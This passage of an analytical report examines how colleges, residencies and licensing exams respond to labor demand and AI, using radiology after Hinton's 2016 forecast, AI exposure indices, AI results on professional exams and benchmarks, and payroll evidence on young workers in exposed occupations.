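Students can move into a growing field only if colleges have room for them. *Skills, Majors, and Jobs* (Conzelmann, Hemelt and colleagues, 2023) measured how American four-year colleges responded to demand, using about 153 million online job ads from 2010 to 2017 and data on where each college's graduates live. The study compared the same major at different colleges. If demand for chemists grows mainly in Baltimore and Washington, a college whose graduates tend to move there would be expected to expand chemistry more than a college whose graduates go elsewhere. To avoid counting jobs that appeared because a college had expanded, the study used only demand growth predictable from national industry trends.

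When job ads for a program's graduates rose by 1 percent over five years, the number of degrees it awarded rose by about 1.3 percent over seven years. The plausible range was wide, from about 0.75 to 1.76 percent. The response was generally smaller over shorter periods, since students need time to finish a major and colleges need time to expand it.

This is a strong response, but it doesn't show that the country trains enough people in growing fields. Nationally, the fields with the fastest growth in job ads tended to have the slowest growth in degrees. For example, ads for education majors rose sharply while education degrees fell relative to other majors. Part of this pattern may be an artifact of using online ads, because technology employers already advertised online in 2010 and other employers moved their ads online later.

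Colleges' response also depended on how much a major costs to teach. Conzelmann and colleagues found no sign that colleges expanded the most expensive third of majors, and highly selective colleges barely responded in any field. Health majors grew strongly with demand, but the researchers attribute this to cheaper majors such as dietetics rather than to nursing, which is expensive to teach. The Upjohn Institute's *Colleges respond to employers’ needs, new research finds* gives new science labs as an example of a cost that may limit expansion.

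Where colleges expanded, they seem to have relied on teachers outside the tenure track and on larger classes. Students took more credits, but the number of upper-level course sections hardly changed. Clinical training is harder to expand this way, because a hospital that takes 20 more trainees has to find patients and supervisors for all of them.

Community colleges train many of the country's nurses and technicians. Grosz (2018), in *Do Postsecondary Training Programs Respond to Changes in the Labor Market?*, studied California's system, the largest in the country. When an occupation's share of employment rose by one percentage point over a decade, its share of degrees and certificates rose by 0.47 points, about half as much. For health and nursing aides, one of the fastest-growing occupations of the 2000s, that was the equivalent of roughly 200 more associate's degrees a year statewide.

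Grosz found no detectable increase in course sections or teachers, which suggests that the additional students mostly filled empty seats or made classes bigger. Expensive programs responded no less than cheap ones, unlike at four-year colleges, but the cost figures came from one college in one year.

A seven-year response is fast enough for an occupation that will keep growing for decades. But if AI raises demand for an occupation and then lowers it within seven years, colleges could still be expanding programs whose graduates can no longer find jobs.

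### Radiology before and after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would interpret medical scans better than these physicians within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, recalls that nobody on stage disagreed.

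American medical students had been losing interest in radiology for years before Hinton spoke. Each March, a national system called the Match assigns applicants to residencies, the supervised practice that follows medical school. Shi (2015), in *May the Match Be Ever In Your Favor*, reports that the number of US applicants for most radiology places fell 39 percent, from 1,117 in 2009 to 680 in 2015. Shi, who was about to start a radiology residency, mainly blamed the weak job market after the recession. Some fellow students were already saying that "machines are going to take over", but they also worried about pay and losing work to other specialties.

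Radiology applications recovered after Hinton's forecast. *Trends in radiology applications over time*, a compilation of official figures on a student forum, lists 808 US medical school seniors who applied in 2016 and 1,005 in 2018, the first Match with applications made after the forecast. The number fell to 873 in 2020, but interest rose to a new peak in 2023.

The table combines Shi's figures with later ones from Radiology Business' *Match Day 2025* (2025) and AuntMinnie (2026), a radiology news site. It covers residencies that begin in the second year after medical school, which make up most of the specialty's places, and includes applicants from foreign medical schools.

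| Match year | Places | Applicants | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 944 | 1,543 | 1.6 |
| 2015 | 999 | 1,141 | 1.1 |
| 2023 | 1,006 | 2,014 | 2.0 |
| 2024 | 1,017 | 1,880 | 1.8 |
| 2025 | 1,057 | 1,759 | 1.7 |
| 2026 | 1,083 | 1,741 | 1.6 |

Most of the decline since 2023 is specific to radiology. In application data from APDR, the association of radiology program directors, radiology had 15.5 percent fewer applicants in the 2026 cycle than in 2023, while the number of residency applicants across all specialties fell by about 2 percent. But in the latest year, radiology lost a smaller share of its applicants than medicine as a whole.

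AI may have contributed to the drop in radiology applicants in the 2024 Match. Those students were the first to apply after the release of ChatGPT, and Francis Deng, a radiologist who analyzes Match data, told Radiology Business that uncertainty about AI was probably one factor. But he also said that radiology had become very hard to get into. By his estimate, only 67 percent of applicants succeeded in 2023, which would have put off weaker candidates the next year. Deng expected applications to recover once students noticed that their chances had improved. His estimated success rate was back to 81 percent in 2025, yet the number of applicants fell again in 2026, by only 1 percent. These totals don't show how much of the decline was due to AI and how much to competition for places.

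The number of radiologists trained also changes less than the number of applicants. Between 2009 and 2015, US applicants fell by 39 percent, but filled places in Shi's figures fell by only about 8 percent, because other applicants, such as graduates of foreign medical schools, took most of the places that US graduates no longer wanted. As long as a profession has more qualified applicants than places, the number of places determines how many people it trains.

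Programs in diagnostic radiology, the branch of radiology focused on interpreting scans, have kept adding places. They offered a record 1,208 in 2025 and, according to AuntMinnie, 1,239 in 2026, of which they filled 98 percent.

### Capability and employment

Gans distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis and his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was about what the technology could do, which was Hinton's field. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans patients would need and whether hospitals could use the technology without a physician.

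Hinton's prediction about capability was partly right. Gans quotes an article by Deena Mousa, who found that most radiology models in 2025 were built to detect a single condition in one type of image, such as nodules in a lung CT scan. AI did well on these narrow tasks when developers had plenty of clean data. But a radiologist would have needed to switch among dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Hinton has since said he meant only image analysis.

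By 2026 AI was also helping radiologists write reports. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes Rad AI software that drafts a report's conclusions and, according to the company's co-founder, saves radiologists close to an hour per shift. Mousa's account of narrow models may already be out of date, since a single model that reads many kinds of scan would remove the need to switch between models. To test Hinton's prediction, researchers would have to compare the newest systems with radiologists on the full mix of scans a hospital sees, rather than rely on figures on jobs and pay.

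Hinton's advice was wrong for the decade in which he gave it. The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez. In May 2026 a recruiting platform counted 7,469 open radiology jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay rose from $351,000 in a 2015 survey to $571,000 in 2025, an increase of 63 percent before adjusting for inflation.

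Diagnosis takes about a third of a radiologist's time, according to Mousa. Radiologists also supervise scans, discuss results with other doctors and teach. If AI took over all diagnosis and nothing else changed, hospitals would need about a third fewer radiologists, and the number of scans would have to rise by half to keep everyone busy. Caseloads rose by 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI tools made imaging faster and cheaper. Growth on that scale would offset about half of the drop in demand for radiologists. Payment rules that require a physician to do the final reading also protect jobs.

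Gans compares radiologists to the canary in a coal mine and takes their survival as a reason to be more confident that AI will not displace people in other jobs. Their survival is less reassuring for occupations where demand is flat, where the task exposed to AI fills most of the day, or where nobody has to sign off on the work. It is also weak evidence of what would happen to radiologists if AI could do their whole job.

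### If programs had taken the advice

American programs filled 4,367 radiology residency places from 2017 to 2020, according to the forum's figures. Those residents needed about five years to train, so nearly all of them would have finished by 2025. If the programs had stopped taking new residents for those four years, employers would have been looking for some 4,000 more radiologists when radiologists were already in short supply.

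Restarting training in 2021 would have produced the first new radiologists in 2026. The recovery would probably have taken longer, because closed programs would have needed to rebuild their teaching staff, and medical students might have hesitated to enter a specialty that had recently stopped accepting trainees.

Radiology has made a smaller cut before. *Supply Demand in Radiology* reports that training places fell from 1,154 in 1996 to 843 in 1998. Among the years it lists, 2014 is the first with more places than 1996. Programs may not have wanted to grow faster, especially when jobs were scarce after 2009, so rebuilding could take less time than the 16 years from 1998 to 2014. Still, these figures show that a cut made in two years can last much longer than the conditions that led to it.

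Training too many radiologists harms the people who followed the profession's advice to join it, whereas a shortage mainly harms patients who wait for results and overworked staff. A radiologist who can't find work has spent nine or ten years on medical school and residency, and often has large debts. She is still a physician and could move to another specialty, but that usually means several more years of residency at a trainee's pay.

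When a forecast is uncertain, a profession can limit the risks of training too many or too few people by changing its intake gradually. A 10 percent cut in radiology would have removed about 110 places a year, which programs could have restored without reopening whole departments. But it would have protected few people if Hinton had been right about jobs. Gradual change therefore works best when evidence about the forecast arrives every year or two.

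The next forecast could be right even though Hinton was wrong about jobs. He based his forecast on systems much narrower than today's AI, and demand for the next occupation may not grow as it has for radiology. But even an accurate forecast of what AI can do would not be enough to justify closing a training program.

### Computer science

Computer science requires no license and has no national limit on places, so student numbers can change more freely than in radiology. Conzelmann and colleagues found a response to demand in engineering, and computer science was one of the cheaper majors behind it. Computer science degrees grew very quickly in the 2010s even though job ads for its graduates grew more slowly than average.

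Degree counts lag students' reactions to AI by years. A student who started a four-year program in fall 2022 chose it before ChatGPT was released and would normally graduate in spring 2026. Degree totals through 2026 therefore mostly reflect choices made before then, apart from students who changed majors or dropped out. New enrollment in 2025 and 2026 is a better measure because those students had seen AI write working code before they applied.

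A sharp fall in new students would not by itself show that AI was the cause. A cobweb model would predict a fall after a decade of rapid growth once graduates had trouble finding jobs, whatever the reason. Conzelmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which information about the chance of finding a job changed students' choice of major much more than information about pay did. A widely repeated forecast that AI will replace programmers could therefore reduce enrollment before AI affects salaries. To separate these causes, researchers could ask applicants what they expect AI to do and check whether those who expect the most from it are more likely to avoid the major, including where hiring is still strong.

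## AI exposure studies and AI results on professional exams

In his advice on radiology, Hinton treated interpreting scans as the whole job. Exposure studies are designed to avoid that mistake by dividing each occupation into tasks and estimating how many of them AI could do or speed up. A high exposure score means AI could change much of the work, but not that employers will need fewer people.

### Building an exposure score for lawyers

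The most widely used exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023). The paper uses O\*NET, a US Labor Department database that lists 19,265 tasks across about 1,000 occupations. Human raters and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, judged whether a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering the quality. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if that would require additional software built around the model, and 0 if neither would be enough.

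For lawyers, the tasks include preparing legal briefs and presenting cases to judges and juries. GPT-4 rated both as needing additional software, so each scored 0.5. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used seven newer models to rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs again, this time based on the AI of 2026.

| Task | 2023 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare legal briefs and opinions, and file appeals | 0.5 | 1 |
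| Present and summarize cases to judges and juries | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If these were a lawyer's only tasks, her exposure would be 0.5 in both years, even though the two ratings moved in opposite directions. A law school that looked only at the average would see no reason to change anything. The task ratings suggest that it should review how it teaches brief writing and can leave trial practice mostly unchanged.

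The last step is to weight the tasks. Eloundou and colleagues count an occupation's core tasks double, while Mouchel and colleagues weight each task by its estimated share of working time. With the 2026 scores, a lawyer who spent 70 percent of her time on briefs would have an exposure of 0.7, and a trial lawyer with the same license who spent 30 percent on them would have 0.3.

The ratings are rough. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a chatbot alone could halve the time a task takes for 81 percent of tasks. But each said no for about 85 percent of tasks, so random answers in those proportions would have agreed about 75 percent of the time. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but did not come from a wide range of occupations.

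### What the indices say about licensed work

Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, compared six earlier indices with their own, based on what people ask Claude and ChatGPT to do. They averaged five of the seven to compare fields. The table shows their results alongside those of Mouchel and colleagues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Field | Steele and Cruz's average | Mouchel and colleagues, compared with the 2023 scores |
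|---|---|---|
| Law | Mostly above the median | Higher: 0.60, up from 0.49 |
| Accounting | Finance mostly above the median | Business and finance slightly higher: 0.55, up from 0.52 |
| Teaching | Mostly above the median | Lower |
| Medicine and nursing | More well-paid jobs with low exposure than any other field | Much lower: general pediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05 |
| Skilled trades | Plumbers and carpenters have low exposure | Lower |

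In the 2023 human ratings, occupations that require the most preparation, including law and pharmacy, had an average exposure score of 0.43, compared with 0.04 for those that require an apprenticeship. Many professions with long lead times are therefore among those whose work AI could change most. Medicine and nursing are partial exceptions because much of their work is physical or face-to-face.

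AI may still be useful to nurses despite nursing's low score, because it can help with a task without halving the time it takes. Critical care nurses, for example, document patients' medical histories and assessment results. The 2023 ratings gave this task full exposure. The version of the 2026 index that reflects actual use of Claude gave it only 0.2, even though people already use Claude for it.

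Teaching's exposure score also needs interpretation. In Steele and Cruz's own index, jobs that involve helping people had the highest exposure, largely because so many people ask Claude for lesson plans and explanations. But teachers and advisers mostly used Claude to check or improve their own work, and they delegated less than people in other jobs did.

The indices agree most about physical work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) proposes another index and reports that its scores have a correlation of about 0.92 with the 2023 scores. Leaving out tasks that AI can't do because they are physical lowered the correlation to about 0.4. A college can therefore be fairly confident that its plumbing program is less exposed than its accounting program, but much less confident about how accounting compares with law.

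### Why the indices disagree

Some AI exposure indices disagree because they measure different things. A 2021 index was based on which human abilities AI could support, and it ranked lawyers and teachers near the top because AI is good with language. Another counted overlaps between job descriptions and AI patents. It ranked wastewater treatment operators highest, probably because equipment is easier to patent than software built on a chatbot.

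Even with the same definition, exposure scores depend on which model does the rating. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 instructions to newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports that AI could affect between 14 and 51 percent of the average job's tasks, depending on the model used. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower. An accounting program could therefore justify a major redesign or no change, depending on which model's scores it chose.

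Mouchel and colleagues found that their scores differed most from those of 2023 in the middle category, which covers tasks that AI could speed up only with additional software or the ability to interpret images. GPT-4 had put 41 percent of tasks there, compared with 12 to 24 percent for the newer models. By convention, each of these tasks counts as half a point. The next table shows how many American workers would be in occupations with exposure above 0.5 if those tasks counted for more or less. The 2026 index has two versions, one that weights the seven models equally and one that gives more weight to models whose ratings match how people use Claude.

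| Credit for tasks that need additional software | 2023 scores (millions of workers) | 2026, equal weights | 2026, matched to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both new versions count more exposed workers than the 2023 scores do when unbuilt software gets no credit, but far fewer when it gets full credit. Mouchel and colleagues conclude that evidence about AI cannot determine how much credit to give, because that depends on what the index is for.

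In professional training, which AI capabilities to count depends at least partly on lead time. A teacher choosing material for next month should count only what AI can do now, while a committee planning for graduates eight years away should also count software that will probably exist by then.

The new ratings matched to Claude use class 18 percent of the tasks that GPT-4 rated as needing additional software as possible with a general AI system alone. They keep 41 percent in the middle class and move 41 percent to no exposure. Half credit for these tasks may therefore have been generous for a plan with a three-year horizon. But the raters and their instructions changed along with the technology, so these figures are only a rough measure of progress.

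When Mouchel and colleagues gave the models no news or research about AI, no information on working conditions, and no instruction to find the slowest part of each task, the count at half credit rose from 39 million workers to 69 million. The seven models were fairly small, so their ratings may underestimate what the largest systems can do.

### How long an exposure score stays valid

Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Exposure Scores* that policy studies in 2026 were still using the 2023 scores. They estimate that the leading models' capabilities rose by 26 percent over those three years on an index from the research group Epoch AI. That percentage is hard to interpret because the index has no natural zero, but the increase shows that the 2023 scores describe an AI system that is no longer at the frontier.

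In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) rate the same tasks for exposure to four stages of AI. These stages include reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and agents, which use software tools to carry out jobs with many steps. The exposure scores run from 0 to 100.

| Stage | First widely available | In wide use at work | Average exposure |
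|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning before ChatGPT | – | – | 12 |
| Chatbots | November 2022 | March 2023 | 27 |
| Reasoning models | September 2024 | January 2025 | 36 |
| Agents | May 2025 | January 2026 | 45 |

Based on these dates, chatbots were the AI in wide use for 22 months and reasoning models for only 12, so a score for either went out of date in less time than a two-year nursing program takes. The share of tasks scoring at least 50 rose from 8 percent for chatbots to 41 percent for agents.

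Reasoning models and agents both came into wide use after NCBE finished the content outlines for the new bar exam and before the first candidates took it.

The rankings of occupations have held up better than the scores themselves. Dominski and colleagues compared several indices with surveys from 2025 and 2026 in which workers reported whether they used generative AI. The 2023 scores, with full credit for additional software, had a correlation of 0.73 with reported use. The increase in Dominski and colleagues' own scores from the first stage to the last had a similar correlation with use. Mouchel and colleagues found that their new index ranked occupations much as the old one had, with a correlation of 0.91, but this fell to 0.54 when they counted only what AI could do without additional software.

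An old score can therefore still help a university decide which programs to review first, but it's a poor guide to how much of each course to replace. Dominski and colleagues' stages also have a weakness, because they are based on current AI models' answers about what earlier systems could have done. The three models' answers differed most on how much agents add.

### The pace of AI and the pace of change at work

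Scores on some AI benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, have risen much faster than the scores above. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments where it has to work out the rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). That increase took eight months, compared with eight and a half years for the new bar exam.

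Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If that rate continued through three years of law school, work that cost $100 in AI fees when a student enrolled would cost about 5 cents when she graduated. A small clinic or law office that can't afford a tool when a course begins may find it almost free by the time the course ends.

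Jobs change more slowly than benchmark scores because a benchmark covers only the part of the work that can be turned into a test. An ARC environment gives the model everything it needs and scores the result automatically. A hospital that adopts AI has to connect it to patient records, protect privacy, retrain staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Exposure scores also leave out most of these obstacles. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) criticizes them for ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast people adopt AI. It also reports smaller productivity gains in field experiments (15 to 30 percent) than in controlled trials (20 to 60 percent).

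The people who work with AI can also limit how much it adds. Steele and Cruz illustrate this with a firm whose reports require both software and analysts:

*reports = 1 / (0.5/A + 0.5/H)*

where A is the effective amount of software and H is the amount of analysts' work. With 10 units of each, the firm produces 10 reports. If better AI doubles A to 20, output rises by a third, to 13.3. Even if the AI became infinitely fast, the firm could produce no more than 20 reports without more work from analysts. If software could easily replace the analysts instead, the same doubling would raise output to 14.8, and further improvements would keep adding to it.

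But AI can spread quickly through individual tasks. Dominski and colleagues found that each new stage of AI came into wide use within four to eight months of its release. CNC machining, by comparison, took a decade or more to become common. In the surveys they used, the share of workers using generative AI averaged 45 percent across occupations and ranged from 5 to 87 percent. A profession should therefore not count on slow adoption to give it time to finish an eight-year reform.

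### AI on licensing exams

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored in about the top 10 percent of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in about the bottom 10 percent.

Eric Martínez (2024) disputed that ranking in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. It compared GPT-4 with candidates who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. Against a typical group of July candidates, GPT-4 would have ranked below the 69th percentile. Among people who passed, it would have been around the 48th percentile overall and only the 15th on essays. Martínez also questioned how the researchers had graded the essays, but he reproduced the multiple-choice score.

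Other professions' exams showed a similar jump between the two generations of models:

- **Medicine:** Kung and colleagues (2023) found that the original ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on US medical licensing questions. Nori and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 beat the pass mark by more than 20 points.
- **Nursing:** Kaneda and colleagues (2023) tested both generations on Japan's national nursing exam. GPT-3.5 answered about 60 percent of the questions correctly and failed, while GPT-4 answered about 80 percent correctly and passed.
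- **Accounting:** Eulerich and colleagues (2023) tried four American accounting certification exams, including the CPA exam. The original ChatGPT averaged 53 percent and failed. GPT-4 averaged 85 percent and passed all of them, but only after the researchers had given it sample questions and tools such as a calculator.

By 2025, AI models had little room left to improve on some of these exams. That August, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for physicians, announced a perfect score on US medical licensing questions. Once a model answers every question on an exam correctly, that exam can't measure how much better the next model is.

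AI also improved on law essays, where GPT-4 had been weakest. In *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (2025), University of Maryland professors graded OpenAI's o3 model on eight of their own final exams and gave it grades from A+ to B. The questions were new, so o3 couldn't have memorized the answers. Its lowest grade was in administrative law, where its answer didn't account for a 2024 Supreme Court decision that had changed how courts review government agencies' actions. An AI system that searches for recent cases could avoid that mistake. The models of 2026 are also considerably stronger than o3.

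### Tests on realistic professional work

Exam questions are short and have answers prepared in advance, so AI companies and researchers have also built tests from real work. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses and accountants. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

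At the launch in September 2025, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 that December and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Stronger models have since come out.

These scores show that AI can do many well-defined professional tasks at an expert's level. They don't show that it could do 83 percent of a nurse's job, because the tasks were computer-based and came with the necessary background. The scores also don't measure how serious the errors were in the other 17 percent of cases, and a care plan that leaves out an allergy is far more dangerous than one with awkward formatting.

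The Remote Labor Index, another test from late 2025, gave a very different result. It tested AI agents on real remote-work projects, and according to Lund and colleagues, the agents completed only 2.5 percent to an acceptable standard. Both results could be correct for the same generation of models, since an agent may do each step well and still fail to deliver a complete project that a client would accept. The 2.5 percent figure is a baseline from before the 2026 models and shouldn't be used to describe what AI can do now.

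Realistic work is also harder to grade. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tests AI on cases like those used in business schools and checks its automatic grading against three trained human graders. The graders independently wrote marking schemes that averaged 10.7 criteria, and pairs of schemes differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. On one case, the graders' scores for the same answer ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Researchers can accept some of this noise when they average over many tasks, but a licensing board must judge each candidate individually.

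### What follows when AI passes an exam

A licensing exam that AI can pass may still test the right things. Nurses have to learn drug-dose arithmetic, for example, even though a calculator can do it. A nurse who understands the calculation is more likely to notice that someone has set a pump to ten times the right dose.

An AI model's score on a professional exam is not good evidence of how it would perform in practice, partly because the exam only samples what a practitioner needs to know. A few hundred questions can represent thousands of situations because people who can answer them usually understand much of the related material too. An AI model may not have the same mix of strengths, so it can pass the exam and still make a mistake that no competent beginner would make. For the same reason, its score is not good evidence that the exam no longer works as a test for people.

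The Maryland exams also show why a supervisor needs this knowledge. The professors knew about the 2024 decision, so they could tell that o3's answer was out of date. A lawyer who had never studied administrative law might have sent the same answer to a client.

However, AI can make an exam less useful even if its questions remain correct and relevant to the job. Suppose that nurses who narrowly pass miss 10 percent of dangerous errors at work, and that those who narrowly fail would miss 30 percent if allowed to practice. The exam then helps protect patients. If AI warnings reduced both rates to 5 percent, or if overreliance on AI raised both to 30 percent, the exam would no longer separate safer nurses from less safe ones.

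A licensing board could give newly licensed nurses AI-written patient summaries with deliberate errors and check whether those with higher exam scores found more of them. If they did, the board would have a good reason to keep testing the knowledge the exam covers. If not, it would need another way to identify people who can check AI's work safely. Experiments on how well people supervise AI are also relevant.

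The exams' omissions are a better reason for concern. In the 2026 ratings, writing briefs was fully exposed to AI and speaking to a jury was not exposed at all, but a written bar exam can test brief writing much more easily than jury speaking. As AI does more of the drafting, a larger share of a lawyer's remaining work may be the kind the exam measures least well.

Testing everything face-to-face would be expensive, and graders might disagree as they did about the business cases. The ability to check AI's work is easier to test. Examiners can give candidates a discharge summary that omits a known allergy and ask what is wrong with it. Graders can agree on the answer in advance, and the question doesn't depend on which AI product wrote the summary.

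## Employment data since generative AI

Payroll records, surveys and job ads show how employment has changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while exposure scores estimate what AI could do to an occupation's work. Total employment in the most exposed American occupations has held up, but the number of young people in them has fallen. The decline matters for licensing because many professions require trainees to complete supervised practice, which they usually do in a junior job.

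### The payroll study

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. It sorted occupations into five groups, mainly by the 2023 exposure scores, and compared employment by age.

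Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew about 10 percent. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, every 100 young workers in 2022 would have become 110 by 2026, but there were only 89:

*1 − 89/110 ≈ 19%*

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample.

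An earlier version of the study, with data through September 2025, reported a 16 percent decline. That figure was adjusted for changes in each firm's overall employment, so it is not comparable with the 19 percent. Without that adjustment, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025 and grew by four points over the next 11 months.

Employers created the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers in exposed jobs did not leave or lose those jobs more often than before. Base pay changed little, although the records leave out bonuses and stock.

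The losses were largest in occupations where people use Claude mainly to hand over whole tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it mainly to support their own work. Young workers also did worse in occupations that depend on the codified knowledge taught in school, and experienced workers did better in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. The pattern for young workers is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, so it is weak evidence that AI is replacing what professional schools teach.

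### Interest rates, over-hiring and timing

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and higher borrowing costs could have reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity left the gap between the most and least exposed young workers at about 18 percentage points. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Their better argument is that the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

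Another objection is that employers hired too many people during the pandemic and later corrected the mistake. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations did rise about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, but it has since fallen about 30 points. The decline had erased the earlier gain by about November 2022, and the remaining 17 points took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level. The gap also remains after excluding technology firms or computer occupations, where over-hiring was most notorious.

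The timing is harder to explain. On the simple measure, the gap began to open almost as soon as ChatGPT came out, before many employers could have reorganized around it. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers concede that once they allow for changes at each firm, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. They attribute the earlier decline at least partly to other causes. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that started in 2024, but the August 2026 revision found that the firm-adjusted estimates were sensitive to how the researchers prepared the data.

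The study's evidence is weakest against the objection that education explains the gap. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation reduces the gap from 18 to 9 points. In the set of firms that starts in 2021, the adjusted gap is only 6 points, which could be due to chance. The adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, because the occupations that employ the most graduates are also among the most exposed to AI. But it may also correct for a separate problem, such as the pandemic's damage to students' education.

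Like recent degree totals, these employment figures mostly reflect the courses that students chose and colleges offered before ChatGPT existed. They can't show whether courses redesigned for AI improve graduates' job prospects, because hardly anyone in the data has completed one.

### Where the payroll and census figures disagree

ADP's clients are larger than the average American firm, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with data from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The table shows the percentage growth in young workers' employment from 2022 to 2024 in the most exposed occupations minus that in the least exposed, in percentage points.

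| Sector | ADP payrolls | Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13 | −2 |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 | −21 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 | +25 |

The two sources agree closely about the sector that includes law and accounting firms and disagree most about the sector that employs most nurses and teachers. A change in how the Census Bureau weights responses to match the population explains part of that disagreement. Using unweighted responses lowers the positive figure by 13 points but does not make it negative. An accounting program therefore has more reason to worry than a nursing school, which has little reason to apply the 19 percent figure to its own graduates.

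### Evidence from Denmark

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used data on whether each workplace had adopted AI, which the American payroll data do not record. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official monthly records. The survey covered 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, legal professionals and teachers.

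*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, first circulated in 2025, found that workers who used chatbots had almost the same changes in earnings and hours as similar workers who did not. It ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release. The March 2026 version keeps this result and also reports that young people's employment in exposed occupations has declined in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encourage chatbot use than at other workplaces.

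This is good evidence against the idea that firms adopt a chatbot and then stop hiring juniors. It does not rule out a market-wide effect of AI, since firms without chatbots might also hire fewer people if they expect to adopt them or are losing business to firms that have. The records also end in December 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to switch occupations, especially into IT support and office work, where employers do not require formal credentials. Licensing prevents this kind of move. A paralegal, for example, cannot practice as a lawyer without a license, even if a chatbot helps them learn the work.

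### Employment after the arrival of agents

Dominski and colleagues used a monthly US government survey to compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. Occupations whose exposure rose most as AI advanced from chatbots to agents did not lose employment overall. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent for every 12-point rise in exposure. Over three-year periods ending in 2025, the corresponding decline was 3 to 5 percent, and there was no such pattern from 2017 to 2022.

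Most of the decline in employment was among young people without a college degree, particularly in office work and customer service. This weakens the argument that the pandemic's effect on college education is the main cause. Remote work is a stronger explanation, because adjusting for how common it is in each occupation reduced the estimate by up to half. Healthcare occupations, whose exposure to AI had risen little, kept their young workers.

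The workforce in exposed occupations became older and better educated, and college graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs there. Changes in hours were small. Among workers aged 30 and over, the share working part-time fell by about 0.7 percentage points for the same rise in exposure. Unemployment did not rise among young people who had already worked in these occupations, which fits the payroll finding that employers are hiring fewer beginners.

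Job ads have also changed since agents improved. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied ads from 1,784 listed US companies. They estimated each company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price moved with weekly growth in agent use on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to hundreds of AI models.

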